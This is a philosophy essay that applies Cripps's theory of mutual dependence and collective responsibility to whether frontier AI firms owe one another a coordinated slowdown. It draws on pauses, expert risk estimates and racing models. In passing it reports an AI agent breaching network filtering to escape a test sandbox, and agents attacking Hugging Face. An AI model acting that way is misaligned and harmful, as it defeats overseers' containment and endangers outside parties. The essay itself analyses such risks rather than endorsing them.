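The rebel who dismisses security as bourgeois does not have it as a goal, so he can be in a collectivity with his family only if he has an interest in security that does not depend on his goals. Cripps takes her account of such interests from the capabilities approach, a theory of well-being developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. On this approach, people can flourish only if they have a real opportunity to exercise certain central functions. Cripps mentions life, health, bodily integrity, practical reason and affiliation. A person has a fundamental interest in keeping any of these capabilities whose loss would prevent them from fully flourishing, whatever they want. One reason for not relying on people's wants is that wants tend to adapt to bad circumstances, so someone can get everything they want and still have a poor life.

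Cripps includes the separatist in the collectivity of people who live in Spain because he depends on Spanish institutions, and so on the other people who live under them, for his life, his health and the chance to plan his future. He might be willing to give these up for independence. Cripps claims only that he and the others depend on each other now, partly because they all need to find some workable solution. She does not claim that he would be better off if Spain stayed as it is, and the best outcome could be two states and two collectivities.

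Trivial interests are not enough to make people a collectivity. Cripps borrows Robert Nozick's example of neighbours who set up a public address system. Even if Nozick has an interest in the system and needs his neighbours to get it, this does not make them a collectivity, because his other goals and interests override this one.

Cripps does not offer a complete theory of human interests, and she accepts that her argument depends on there being one. If the interests of capable adults were only their goals, her definition would still cover babies and severely disabled people, but it would leave out this second rebel and some of the separatists. It would still cover the strangers on the island, since each of them has survival as a goal.

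### Sheehy and Graham

Two earlier philosophers argued that groups do not need shared intentions. Sheehy imagines four egoists who escape from prison separately and arrive by chance at the same riverbank. Guards are close behind, and the boat moored there is too big for one person to row. Each man rows only to save himself and would sincerely deny that he belongs to a group. Sheehy thinks rowing makes them a group, because together they determine the boat's speed, which limits how each of them can row. He thinks traders in a commodities market are also a group, because although they see each other as adversaries, together they make up a market that constrains them all.

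Keith Graham's main example is a clique. According to the review of *Practical Reasoning in a Social World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, its members know each other so well that their conversation assumes a shared history and sense of humour, which excludes other people. They may exclude others without meaning to and without realising that they are a clique.

Cripps builds on both writers, but they use "collectivity" and "social group" for the same thing, whereas she thinks social groups are only one kind of collectivity. A collectivity is a social group if its members depend on each other because of some social fact, or if their goal involves such a fact. A village cricket side is a social group, but the four prisoners are not. Her definition of a collectivity therefore contains no social concepts, so it avoids the circularity she finds in Gilbert.

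Cripps also makes a more modest claim than Sheehy about what groups are. He holds that they are material objects made of people, much as a table is made of its parts, and that they have their own role in explaining events. Cripps claims only that we can't state some truths without referring to collectivities. She disagrees with Graham about cases like a crew sailing a ship. Graham seems to treat this as coordination between individuals, reserving "collective action" for cases that involve a corporate body. She thinks he simply assumes that only social cases are relevant.

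Cripps's definition also makes people a group sooner than Sheehy's does. Sheehy's prisoners become a group as they row, but on Cripps's definition they are already a collectivity on the bank, because none of them can escape without the others. This difference would matter to anyone who thinks a group can have a duty to start cooperating.

### Three tests for a real group

To show that mutual dependence makes people a real group even when none of them thinks so, Cripps adapts three conditions from Graham:

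1. Some of the members' acts have a significance that we can capture only by referring to the group.
2. The group does something distinct from what its members do.
3. The group outlasts changes of member.

The acts are significant, in Cripps's sense, because they combine to affect precisely the people who depend on one another. She argues that we cannot replace talk of the group with talk of individuals, because the same fact about a group can come about in indefinitely many ways. A team can regroup, for example, through any number of combinations of movements by its players. An election illustrates the second condition, since each American voter could only vote for Barack Obama, but the electorate elected him. The third condition applies only to lasting collectivities. A pop band can replace a singer and carry on, but Cripps accepts that short-lived collectivities such as Sheehy's prisoners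 will fail it.

She then describes people who own second homes around a village green. The village has no community feeling, and the owners visit on different days, so none of them knows whether the others use the green. Each wants it to be pleasant for their own sake, and any of them could spoil it, for example by dropping litter. One owner may pick up litter while another puts out food for the birds and a third leaves his spiked boots at home, or they may divide these things up differently. Only the owners as a whole keep the green pleasant, through the combination of these acts, so Cripps thinks we miss part of the acts' significance if we look at each owner alone. If some of them sell their houses to people who also want a pleasant green, the collectivity continues.

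In Cripps's next case, four young men from rival gangs wash up on an island, where each will die unless they cooperate to find food and build a shelter. They hate each other so much that they deny this and spend their time trying to kill one another. Cripps counts them as a collectivity. When one of them attacks another, he also helps destroy his own chance of survival, which we can see only by looking at how the four depend on each other. The disaster could happen in countless ways, depending on who strikes first and who runs off with the food, and Cripps attributes it to the collectivity rather than to any one of them. If two of the men left on a raft and members of other gangs washed ashore, the collectivity would survive. She extends her account to a pack of hyenas hunting a lion, an example she takes from Graham, though hyenas cannot be aware of having any intentions.

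The review of Graham's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews favours an intentionalist approach and would probably disagree. It holds that we can describe the clique well by saying that certain people jointly but unintentionally made someone else feel frozen out, without adding a corporate body. Likewise, we could say that the owners jointly keep the green pleasant without realising it. This objection is stronger against Sheehy than against Cripps, who does not claim that the owners make up a further object. But Cripps does need to show that the owners belong together in a way that blond people do not.

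Cripps's tests give less support than she suggests to the claim that mutual dependence makes people a group. The number of blond people in Spain can fall by three in indefinitely many ways, and the blond population outlasts each of its members. So an aggregate can pass the third test, and the argument about indefinitely many combinations applies to it too. The owners differ from blond people mainly because what each owner does affects whether the others get what they want, which is the mutual dependence already in Cripps's definition. The tests therefore won't persuade an intentionalist who doubts that dependence is enough to make people a group. Cripps's better argument is that we have good reason to care about this relation, whatever we call the people in it, since the gang members, for example, will die if each considers only his own next move.

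### Is the definition too strong or too weak?

Someone might object that the definition is too strong, because it requires every member to depend on every other. A state can run its hospitals and police even if some people pay no tax, so each resident may not depend on all the rest.

Cripps replies in part that a group can be a collectivity even if most of its members do nothing. Many women did not campaign with the suffragettes, but she still thinks women as a whole were a collectivity, because votes for all women meant a vote for each. Similarly, Fathers for Justice, a British campaign group, is an active subset of the divorced fathers who are unhappy with their legal access to their children. This reply stretches the idea of dependence a little, because the suffragettes did not need every woman's help. Each woman depended on the others only in the sense that she could not get the vote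 unless they got it too.

For goals that do not have to be achieved for everyone at once, Cripps says people can cooperate by refraining from certain acts. A country can be safe even if some people do not pay taxes, but it needs everyone to refrain from poisoning the drinking water or bombing public places, since with modern technology even one person could cause devastation. This is plausible, but it could make the definition very broad. Any two neighbours could kill each other, so each depends on the other's restraint to stay alive. Cripps might not mind, since she suggests that someone could use her definition to argue that all of humanity is a collectivity, with common interests in preserving the environment and avoiding nuclear war. But if restraint from violence is always enough, almost any people within reach of each other would count as a collectivity.

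The opposite objection is that the definition is too weak, because it would count people as a group when they would merely benefit from cooperating. Perhaps you and I would both get fitter if we went running together, but neither of us wants to. It would be odd to call us a group with the goal of running together. Cripps agrees, but replies that we are not mutually dependent, because each of us can get fit alone even if cooperating would benefit us both.

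She illustrates the difference with several climbers who have each got halfway up Monte Rosa independently when the weather turns. If they all want to get down, but can do so only by roping together and pooling all their equipment, they are a collectivity, even if none of them cares what happens to the others. If each could get down alone, but it would be faster or more pleasant to go together, they are not a collectivity, although they would become one if they all decided to descend together.

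If some of the climbers still want to go on to the summit, they do not all have the goal of getting down, so they can be a collectivity only through a fundamental interest. Cripps then requires that their lives or other fundamental interests are at stake if they do not retreat, and that none of them can get down alone but all of them can if they cooperate. They are not a collectivity if the weather has made the ascent only slightly riskier, or if some of them could descend independently, however badly the rest need their help.

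## Whether the AI firms depend on one another in the required way

The AI firms have to pass the same test as the climbers. There must be something that each firm wants or needs and can get only if the others cooperate. It is not enough that all the firms would be better off at a slower pace.

Cripps wrote about human beings. A company has goals, but it has no life, health or bodily integrity to lose, so it has no fundamental interests in her sense. If the required dependence exists, either the firms depend on one another to achieve their goals, or the fundamental interests at stake belong to people.

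### What the firms might need one another for

Every company wants to stay in business, but this does little to make the firms depend on one another. A catastrophe on the largest scale would destroy them all. Short of that, one firm's collapse would usually benefit its rivals.

Public trust looks more promising, since a disaster at one firm could turn people against the whole industry. But Amodei's strategy relies on a firm being able to earn trust separately. In the second of his essays on pacing, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says that after a few of these conversations the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This could work only if a firm gets a better reputation than its rivals by behaving better than they do. The firms would benefit from one another's good conduct,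 but that isn't enough to show the required dependence, since two people who could get fit by running together would benefit from each other too.

Their stated missions fit Cripps's definition better. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders wanted to reduce the risk from everyone's models, not only their own. OpenAI has long described its mission as making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Neither firm can succeed if another loses control of a model that then does catastrophic damage. So firms that sincerely hold such missions depend on one another, much like the strangers on the island, whether or not they like each other.

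But a company can drop its mission. The teenage rebel who calls security bourgeois still has an interest in it, which keeps him in the collectivity with his family. A company has no such underlying interest, so it could leave the collectivity by rewriting its mission statement. A firm that cared only about profit would never have been a member. The duty would therefore apply to firms that already care about safety but not to those that most need it.

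The people who run the firms do have fundamental interests, starting with their lives. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. If that is anywhere near right, the executives resemble Cripps's gang members, who each need the others' cooperation to stay alive but would rather fight. This collectivity would consist of people rather than companies, but that is manageable because a chief executive would cooperate mainly through decisions about the company. A worse problem is that everyone else shares the executives' interest in staying alive. The life of a bus driver in Lima depends just as much on what the firms do, so Cripps's rule that a collectivity includes everyone who is mutually dependent gives no reason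 to include Sam Altman and exclude her.

That makes humanity the group, an idea Cripps suggests for nuclear war and the environment. The firms would then be humanity's active subset, as the suffragettes were among women. The comparison is awkward because the suffragettes were working for what all women needed, whereas the firms, by their own account, are producing the danger. They are more like residents who could poison the drinking water and who cooperate by not doing so. The dependence also runs mostly one way, since the driver needs the firms to hold back and they need nothing from her. Cripps could reply, as she does about the vote, that safety is a good nobody can have unless the others have it too. But in that sense everyone is in a group with everyone else whenever a danger is global, so we can't use membership to determine who has to act.

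Treating humanity as the group helps explain why the firms owe restraint to everyone whose life is at risk. If only their missions made them a collectivity, they would owe it to one another, not to the public. But if humanity is the group, the claim that the firms are themselves a group has little content left. Their power to prevent the harm is what distinguishes them from the driver, and Cripps's definition concerns shared goals and interests, not power.

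We can extend Cripps's approach to pick out a smaller group. Suppose the danger stays tolerable only if every firm at the frontier holds back. Then each firm's restraint protects people only if the others hold back too, so the firms depend on one another in a way the driver does not. Cripps does not define a collectivity this way, since a firm could depend on the others like this without wanting the outcome. But this relation is objective, as hers is, and we can check whether it holds.

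### Slowing down alone

Much of the evidence for dependence comes from the firms' own staff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the signatories of the July statement as acknowledging that no lab is in a position to ease off alone. *Pacing the Frontier* is more careful, referring to pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally, which a company can resist. In a comment published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is "willing" to stop alone, which doesn't mean that none is able to. A firm that could stop alone, but keeps going because a competitor might get ahead, doesn't need the other firms' help to stop.

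Gao's next sentence is more relevant: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." It concerns what a slowdown would achieve, where the case for dependence is much stronger. If the leading firm stops alone, the frontier stands still only until the next firm catches up, and a firm in third place can't slow the frontier at all by stopping alone.

In August 2026, OpenAI tested what one firm can do alone by announcing a two-week pause in some of its training. According to Fortune (2026), it had never before paused any development over safety. It had rated the cybersecurity risk from its unreleased model Astra as "Critical", a threshold at which its own rules required a pause. TechSpot adds that OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, remained on hold. Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*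 (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

The second pause went further. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working in a sealed test environment found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot outside. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the newspaper Beijing Business Today, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its newest models and said it would start a fresh training run instead of resuming the one involved. ChatGPT and the service it sells to developers kept running. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

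So competition does not make it impossible for a firm to stop. But OpenAI was trying to fix its own containment and monitoring, which a firm can do whatever its rivals are doing. It wasn't trying to hold back the frontier, and a short pause would hardly have been enough to do that. A firm that pauses for a few weeks loses only a small part of any substantial lead, and customers keep paying for its existing products. If it stopped for a year, its rivals could overtake it, and the frontier would advance anyway.

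Anthropic's behaviour in November supports the same conclusion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants a law under which firms would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own. We would expect this difference if the firm could manage a short delay alone but a longer one only if other firms waited too. It does not prove this, since Amodei calls the measures first steps and the wait could get longer.

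David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, thinks the firms are making excuses. When they called for a slowdown in September, he told them that they are the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him as saying that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". He also told the firms to stop asking for a government approval process and for an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them form a cartel.

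Sacks told the firms to *agree*, which takes at least two parties, so his advice assumes that they can do together what he does not claim any of them can do alone. He denies only that they need the government. Altman partly accepts this. According to Huamani and Chan, he said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Sacks may be too relaxed about the law, since competition authorities tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back a product. Such an agreement can resemble a cartel, a word Sacks himself used. If he is right, though, the firms can't use the need for government action as an excuse, and they still depend on one another.

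### Who would have to cooperate

Five days before Constantin's article appeared, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had given the opposite advice, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese won't. The American firms' cooperation is enough if Sacks is right that they are the frontier, but if Bessent is right, the group whose restraint is needed must also include developers in China.

Amodei's September remarks suggest that both could be right about different slowdowns. He thinks the lead over Chinese projects limits how long firms in democratic countries can slow down. If so, a slowdown shorter than the lead needs only those firms, while a longer one also needs the Chinese developers. Whether the Chinese developers belong to the group therefore depends on how long the slowdown has to last.

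The lead is also hard to measure. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and said a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced it would release the weights of its model Kimi K3, letting anyone run and modify it. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that American chief executives were by then arguing they couldn't slow down for fear of China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead is supposed to cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. Without answers, nobody can say exactly when the Chinese developers' restraint becomes necessary.

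Which firms belong to the group also depends on which danger the slowdown is meant to prevent. Amodei worries that people will lose control of AI and that authoritarian states will build it first. Chinese developers have as much reason as anyone to fear a loss of control, and they could cause one, so they belong to the group that has to prevent it. But they can hardly belong to a group whose aim is to stay ahead of them. Cripps's definition allows people to depend on one another for some things while being opposed on others, like her gang members, who need one another for food and shelter although each wants the others dead.

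Amodei does treat the Chinese government as a possible partner on the first danger. According to Huamani and Chan, he outlined several levels of agreement in September. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Even so, he argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The superpowers needed each other's restraint despite their distrust. American and Chinese developers could also depend on one another despite theirs, though distrust makes them less likely to act on that dependence.

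Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models, so a chip maker like Nvidia could slow every developer down by selling fewer chips. But the developers could also slow down while Nvidia went on selling as before, which means chip makers don't meet Cripps's requirement that the goal be out of reach without their help. If Chinese developers refuse to cooperate, however, a long slowdown might be possible only if chip makers withheld the hardware that would let those developers catch up. In that case, the chip makers would belong to the group.

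A longer slowdown needs more firms to take part. A firm some way behind the frontier can't spoil a slowdown of a few weeks, but it could catch up with the leaders and overtake them if they held back for long enough. Young companies such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, whose chief executive signed the July statement, would then have to take part too, and they would have the most to gain by refusing.

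This turnover would not destroy the group. Just as the second-home owners remain a collectivity when some of them sell, the frontier firms would still need one another's restraint if one closed and a newcomer replaced it. The group would also survive a merger of two firms. It would disappear only if all of them merged, because mutual dependence requires at least two firms. A firm can leave by giving up frontier development, but not by denying that it ever belonged. In this respect, dependence is a firmer basis for a group than a joint commitment, which a firm can avoid by never expressing readiness for one.

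### From dependence to duty

Even if the firms are mutually dependent, it is a further step to say that they have a duty. At the end of her paper, Cripps first draws a merely prudential conclusion. People who can each be better off only by cooperating have a reason of self-interest to form a joint commitment, if they don't yet have one. She then sketches a moral argument, which she calls "the merest sketch of a highly complex question". It runs roughly as follows:

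1. The members of some collectivities can secure a fundamental human interest only by cooperating.
2. Losing such an interest would be a great harm.
3. We have a moral duty to cooperate to save others from great harm if the cost to each of us is slight.
4. Because the dependence is mutual, the cost is slight, provided that the burdens are fairly shared.
5. So the members owe one another their cooperation.

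The first premise is about human interests, specifically people's lives, so the collectivity is again humanity. The argument doesn't apply to the firms' missions or survival, because a company's bankruptcy is not a great harm of the kind Cripps has in mind. The third premise applies to the firms, since a duty to save others from harm falls on those able to do it, whether or not those others run AI companies.

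Cripps's second premise concerns a harm that will happen unless people cooperate. AI poses only a risk of harm, and people disagree about how large it is. Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hubinger's figure is one person's estimate, but reducing a risk of everyone's death would be worth some sacrifice even if the risk were far below one in ten. Cooperation must also be able to reduce the risk. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly lower the chance of something going seriously wrong. Someone who doubts that researchers would know what to do with the time has less reason to accept the duty.

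Cripps calls the third premise relatively uncontroversial, and it is, at least where one person can carry out the rescue alone. If the rescue takes several people and the rest refuse, my cooperation may achieve nothing, and the premise does not settle what I should do then. It also leaves open whether to read "we have a duty" collectively or distributively.

The firms are most likely to object to the fourth premise. Cripps thinks that someone who cooperates to secure an interest of their own should end up better off, because they get that interest in return. This is true if we compare everybody cooperating with nobody cooperating. But a firm might do better still by racing while the others hold back, which is why Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

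Some of the costs are known. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives a figure for one safeguard, and it is substantial for companies that are short of computing power. OpenAI also put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. But Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period and the delay to its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what a long slowdown would cost, but investors evidently did not think a modest one would be ruinous.

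A leading firm fears losing its lead most, and whether reciprocity works as Cripps says it does depends on what the firms agree to. If they agree to limit the speed of development, everyone slows down and the leader stays in front. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. If they agree to a ceiling on capability instead, the firms behind can keep advancing until they reach it, and the leader loses its lead. So a leader has reason to prefer a speed limit, while the firms behind have reason to be suspicious of one because it makes catching up harder. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That doesn't make Amodei insincere, but it shows why Cripps needs the condition that burdens be fairly shared, since the same agreement could burden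 one firm much more than another.

Cripps weighs the burden of cooperating against people's other fundamental interests and moral ties. If an agreement made a firm lose its lead, shareholders would lose money and some employees might lose their jobs, but nobody's life or health depends on which company has the best model. These losses are real but slight next to a serious risk to millions of lives, and it is hard to believe that a duty to prevent harm on that scale lapses as soon as it requires more than a slight sacrifice in absolute terms.

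A better reason a firm can give for keeping its lead is that the frontier is safer with a careful company in front. Amodei says the leader can do more to pull the others towards good practice, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But every firm can think of itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right. The reason is also much weaker when the others are slowing down too, because the firm no longer has to choose between leading and leaving the frontier to somebody reckless.

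Without reciprocity, the fourth premise fails for any long slowdown. A firm that stopped for a year while its rivals raced could lose its position and leave the public no safer, so Cripps's argument does not require it to stop. The argument does apply to the earlier step of seeking an agreement, which involves very little sacrifice. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed at a staff meeting coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, and that consensus might be difficult. A firm that finds agreement difficult has a reason to keep negotiating, and the disadvantage of slowing down alone does not excuse it from trying.

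## Responsibility for harm that no one planned together

Cripps's argument from mutual dependence requires people to cooperate only when it demands little of each of them, so a firm can object that a long slowdown would be too great a sacrifice. Another argument, in her 2013 book *Climate Change and the Moral Agent*, could require more. It starts from the duty not to cause serious harm, which most people think is stricter than the duty to help. This duty is hard to apply to climate change because hardly anyone seems to breach it. Leaving one car at home makes no noticeable difference to the climate, although billions of people's emissions together do great damage.

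### Cripps's three conditions

Cripps's answer is that people can be responsible together for serious harm that results from "the predictable aggregation of avoidable individual actions", even if nobody intended the harm or meant to act as a group. By serious harm she means the loss of a fundamental interest. She calls this weakly collective responsibility. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, sets out three conditions that Cripps takes to be enough for it:

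1. The people's acts together caused harm, and they knew or could reasonably have foreseen that this would happen.
2. They all knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, that enough others were in a similar position for their combined acts to cause harm.
3. Each could have avoided contributing at less than comparable cost.

As Placani explains, "weakly" describes the group, not the responsibility. The group's members need no common goal or interest, so the account could cover the AI firms even if they turn out not to depend on each other.

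Cripps also needs a rule for who belongs to the group, since everyone emits some carbon dioxide just by breathing. She counts people as members if they contribute more than a certain level, set so that no harm would occur if everyone kept to it. In the climate case, members must also be able to cut the excess without losing a fundamental interest. The rule therefore excludes people who burn fuel only to cook and keep warm, but includes those who take pleasure trips in private planes.

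The rule works best for contributions that people can make larger or smaller. In *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, Cripps imagines hundreds of people crowding onto a bridge that can hold only fifty, with children swimming below. If there are two hundred people, each one's safe contribution is a quarter of a person, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to step on. AI firms can apply the rule more easily because they can adjust how fast they work and how much they test.

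The firms probably meet the second condition, because they are few and watch each other closely. The evidence that they can foresee the danger is also strong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios quoted Altman as saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes how a race between developers makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

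The third condition is best read as comparing what a contributor would give up with what the victims stand to lose. On that reading, the firms easily meet it, because their losses would be small compared with the lives at risk. Some precautions may even be cheap. One suggestion from the expert survey is a jointly owned insurance company, which developers could use to police one another and share safety research.

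A case in Jubb's *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility* suggests that the three conditions are too easy to meet. A supermarket opens in a neighbourhood, and so many people switch to it that the small shops close. In a society without a safety net, the shopkeepers may fall into serious poverty. The customers could have foreseen this, knew that others were switching too, and could have kept using the old shops for a little more money. Yet Jubb doesn't think they owe the shopkeepers anything special. He thinks society as a whole should protect people whose businesses fail because of legitimate competition.

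If he is right, Cripps needs to add the condition that the contributors had no right to act as they did. That condition would protect a frontier AI firm from responsibility for putting a rival out of business. It would help a firm that endangers the public much less, because no safety net could make up for a catastrophe, and most of the people at risk are not competing with anyone.

### Few firms and large contributions

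Unlike greenhouse gas emitters, the firms are few enough that each one's contribution is noticeable. One firm's failure could also cause the whole harm by itself, whereas no single driver could overheat the planet.

An invented example illustrates both differences. Suppose five firms each run an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster next year. The chance that all five avoid a disaster is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

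| Invented case | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Five firms at 2% each | 9.6% |
| Four firms at 2% and one at 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Five firms at 0.2% each | 1.0% |
| Fifty firms at 0.2% each | 9.5% |

A firm that cuts its own risk from 2% to 0.2% lowers the total risk by 1.7 percentage points, even if the other four change nothing. That reduction is an enormous benefit if a disaster would kill millions of people. So a firm cannot excuse itself, as a driver might, by saying that its conduct makes no difference.

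Cripps defines her threshold as a level at which there would be no harm, but any chance above zero might lead to a disaster. To apply it here, we have to replace "no harm" with a total risk that the public could reasonably accept, and people will disagree about what that is. If it were 1%, each of the five firms could run a risk of 0.2%, and any firm above that would be a member of the group. With fifty firms, the limit would fall to about 0.02% each. A firm could then become a member without changing what it does, because others had entered the market.

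### Separate risks and racing

So far, the 9.6% is only a sum of separate risks, not something the five firms produce together. If one firm causes a disaster, the other four took similar chances but did not help to cause it, just as one drunk driver does not help to cause another's crash. Cripps's first condition requires people's acts to cause harm in combination, and here only the probabilities combine. Nor do we need a theory of collective responsibility to criticise these firms. If the public should accept a total risk of at most 1%, a firm that runs a 2% risk is already acting unacceptably by itself.

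The fifty firms are closer to Cripps's polluters. Each might reasonably run a 0.2% risk if it were the only firm, but fifty such risks are too many. Still, a single firm would cause any disaster, so we could hold all fifty responsible for the level of risk at most.

Racing is different because each firm takes more risk partly in response to what the others do. Suppose that each of the original five firms would keep its risk at 0.2% if the others did the same, but each cuts its testing to keep up and ends up at 2%. The combined risk is again 9.6%. If one firm has a disaster, however, the other four helped to make it careless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which companies match one another's cuts to safety and end up in much the same positions in the race.

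Firms have come close to writing this response into their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A firm that met these conditions would do more than copy a reckless rival, but its safeguards would still depend partly on what the rival did.

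Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. These results may not apply to companies, which have lawyers and must protect their reputations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability and the value of a reliable product can encourage it.

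In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much racing adds to the danger. In his model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, but each lab takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early. Under these conditions, the labs devote half their computing power to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule set the best pace for the three labs jointly, the probability would be about 6%.

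Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison matters more than the number. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the probability to about 4%.

In the model, if one lab slows to the jointly best pace, the other two cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. But if the prize is small enough compared with what every surviving lab keeps, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up. So we can't assume that a firm's speed always makes the others less careful.

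Gan's results also make it hard to divide responsibility for a race. Competition for the prize accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule if he removes it from the model first, but only 39% if he first makes each lab count all the danger it adds. Both figures are correct because the two causes strengthen each other. We would face a similar problem in saying what share of a disaster each racing firm had caused. Jubb thinks contribution is a good basis for dividing costs when people act voluntarily and without coordination, but hard to measure when their actions depend on one another. On his view, responsibility for racing would be harder to divide than responsibility for separate risks that add up.

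Racing is therefore the better candidate for collective responsibility. Each racing firm can say that it would have been careful if the others had been, and this may be true of all of them. Firms whose risks are separate cannot say this. But the race may still be avoidable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that would both lose everything in a disaster. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because even a selfish firm does better by holding back. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, so neither firm gains by changing alone, but they could avoid the race if each expected the other to hold back.

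If the real firms are in that middle range, competition partly excuses each firm individually but not the group. If the danger is greater, the excuse is weaker still, because a firm that understood the danger would have a selfish reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product. So a firm that hides its progress makes it harder for the others to be careful, even if its own models never harm anyone.

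### Responsibility before any harm

Cripps's conditions apply to harm that people have already caused, but the catastrophe the AI firms fear may never happen. If firms can be responsible only for harm that has occurred, the five racing firms share no responsibility unless one of them has the bad luck to cause a catastrophe.

That seems too lenient. Someone who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has done something terrible, even if the chamber is empty. He is responsible for the risk he imposed, though he caused no death. In the same way, five firms that race could already be responsible together for raising the chance of disaster from 1% to 9.6%. This extends Cripps's account by replacing "caused harm" in the first condition with "caused a serious risk of harm". She has some reason to accept this change, since the people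 on her bridge seem to be doing something wrong before it collapses.

Everybody imposes risks, and we don't blame drivers for doing so if they drive carefully. Jubb notes that if doctors had to pay the full cost of every mistake, they would refuse to try riskier treatments, and some patients would suffer. A rule that made AI firms answer for every risk could similarly delay useful medicines. So the firms should answer only for risks that they could not reasonably expect the public to accept. The extra risk from racing is harder to defend because it may bring the public very little. In the example, the firms could have offered much the same products somewhat later with about a tenth of the risk.

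There is also a practical reason to assign responsibility before a disaster, which is that responsibility that began only afterward would do little for the victims. Jubb argues that people should have to pay for a harm they contributed to only if paying would not cripple them. No AI firm could pay for millions of deaths without going bankrupt, and the worst disaster would leave nobody to pay.

### Responsibility without a collective duty

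If the firms are already responsible together for the risk that their race creates, they may seem to have a collective duty to stop racing. Cripps draws this inference for climate change. Placani quotes her as saying that the duty that corresponds to weakly collective responsibility is "naturally a collective one", a duty to do something about the harm together. In *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, Cripps (2020) also describes it as the putative duty of a putative group to organise as far as necessary to achieve the result.

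De Haan argues that a group can be collectively responsible for harm without having breached a collective duty. In an invented case, three firms each release an AI agent that buys medical supplies. Each firm tests its own agent thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, but the agents interact in a way that leaves hospitals without oxygen. No firm could have discovered this from its own tests, although the three sets of results together would have revealed it. It might seem fair to hold the firms collectively responsible, because between them they had everything they needed to prevent the harm. But they had no shared way of making decisions, so under the Moral Agency Principle, which de Haan accepts, they could not have had a duty as a group to compare their results. They therefore did not breach one.

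Jubb gives an example of someone who is responsible for harm without having done anything wrong. If you leave your dog in the garden for an hour and it digs its way out and ruins your neighbour's washing, you should pay for the washing, although you did nothing wrong by going out. The example only partly supports de Haan, because having to pay for damage is not the same as deserving blame. It is harder to see how the three firms could be to blame together if neither the group nor any single firm failed to do something it should have done.

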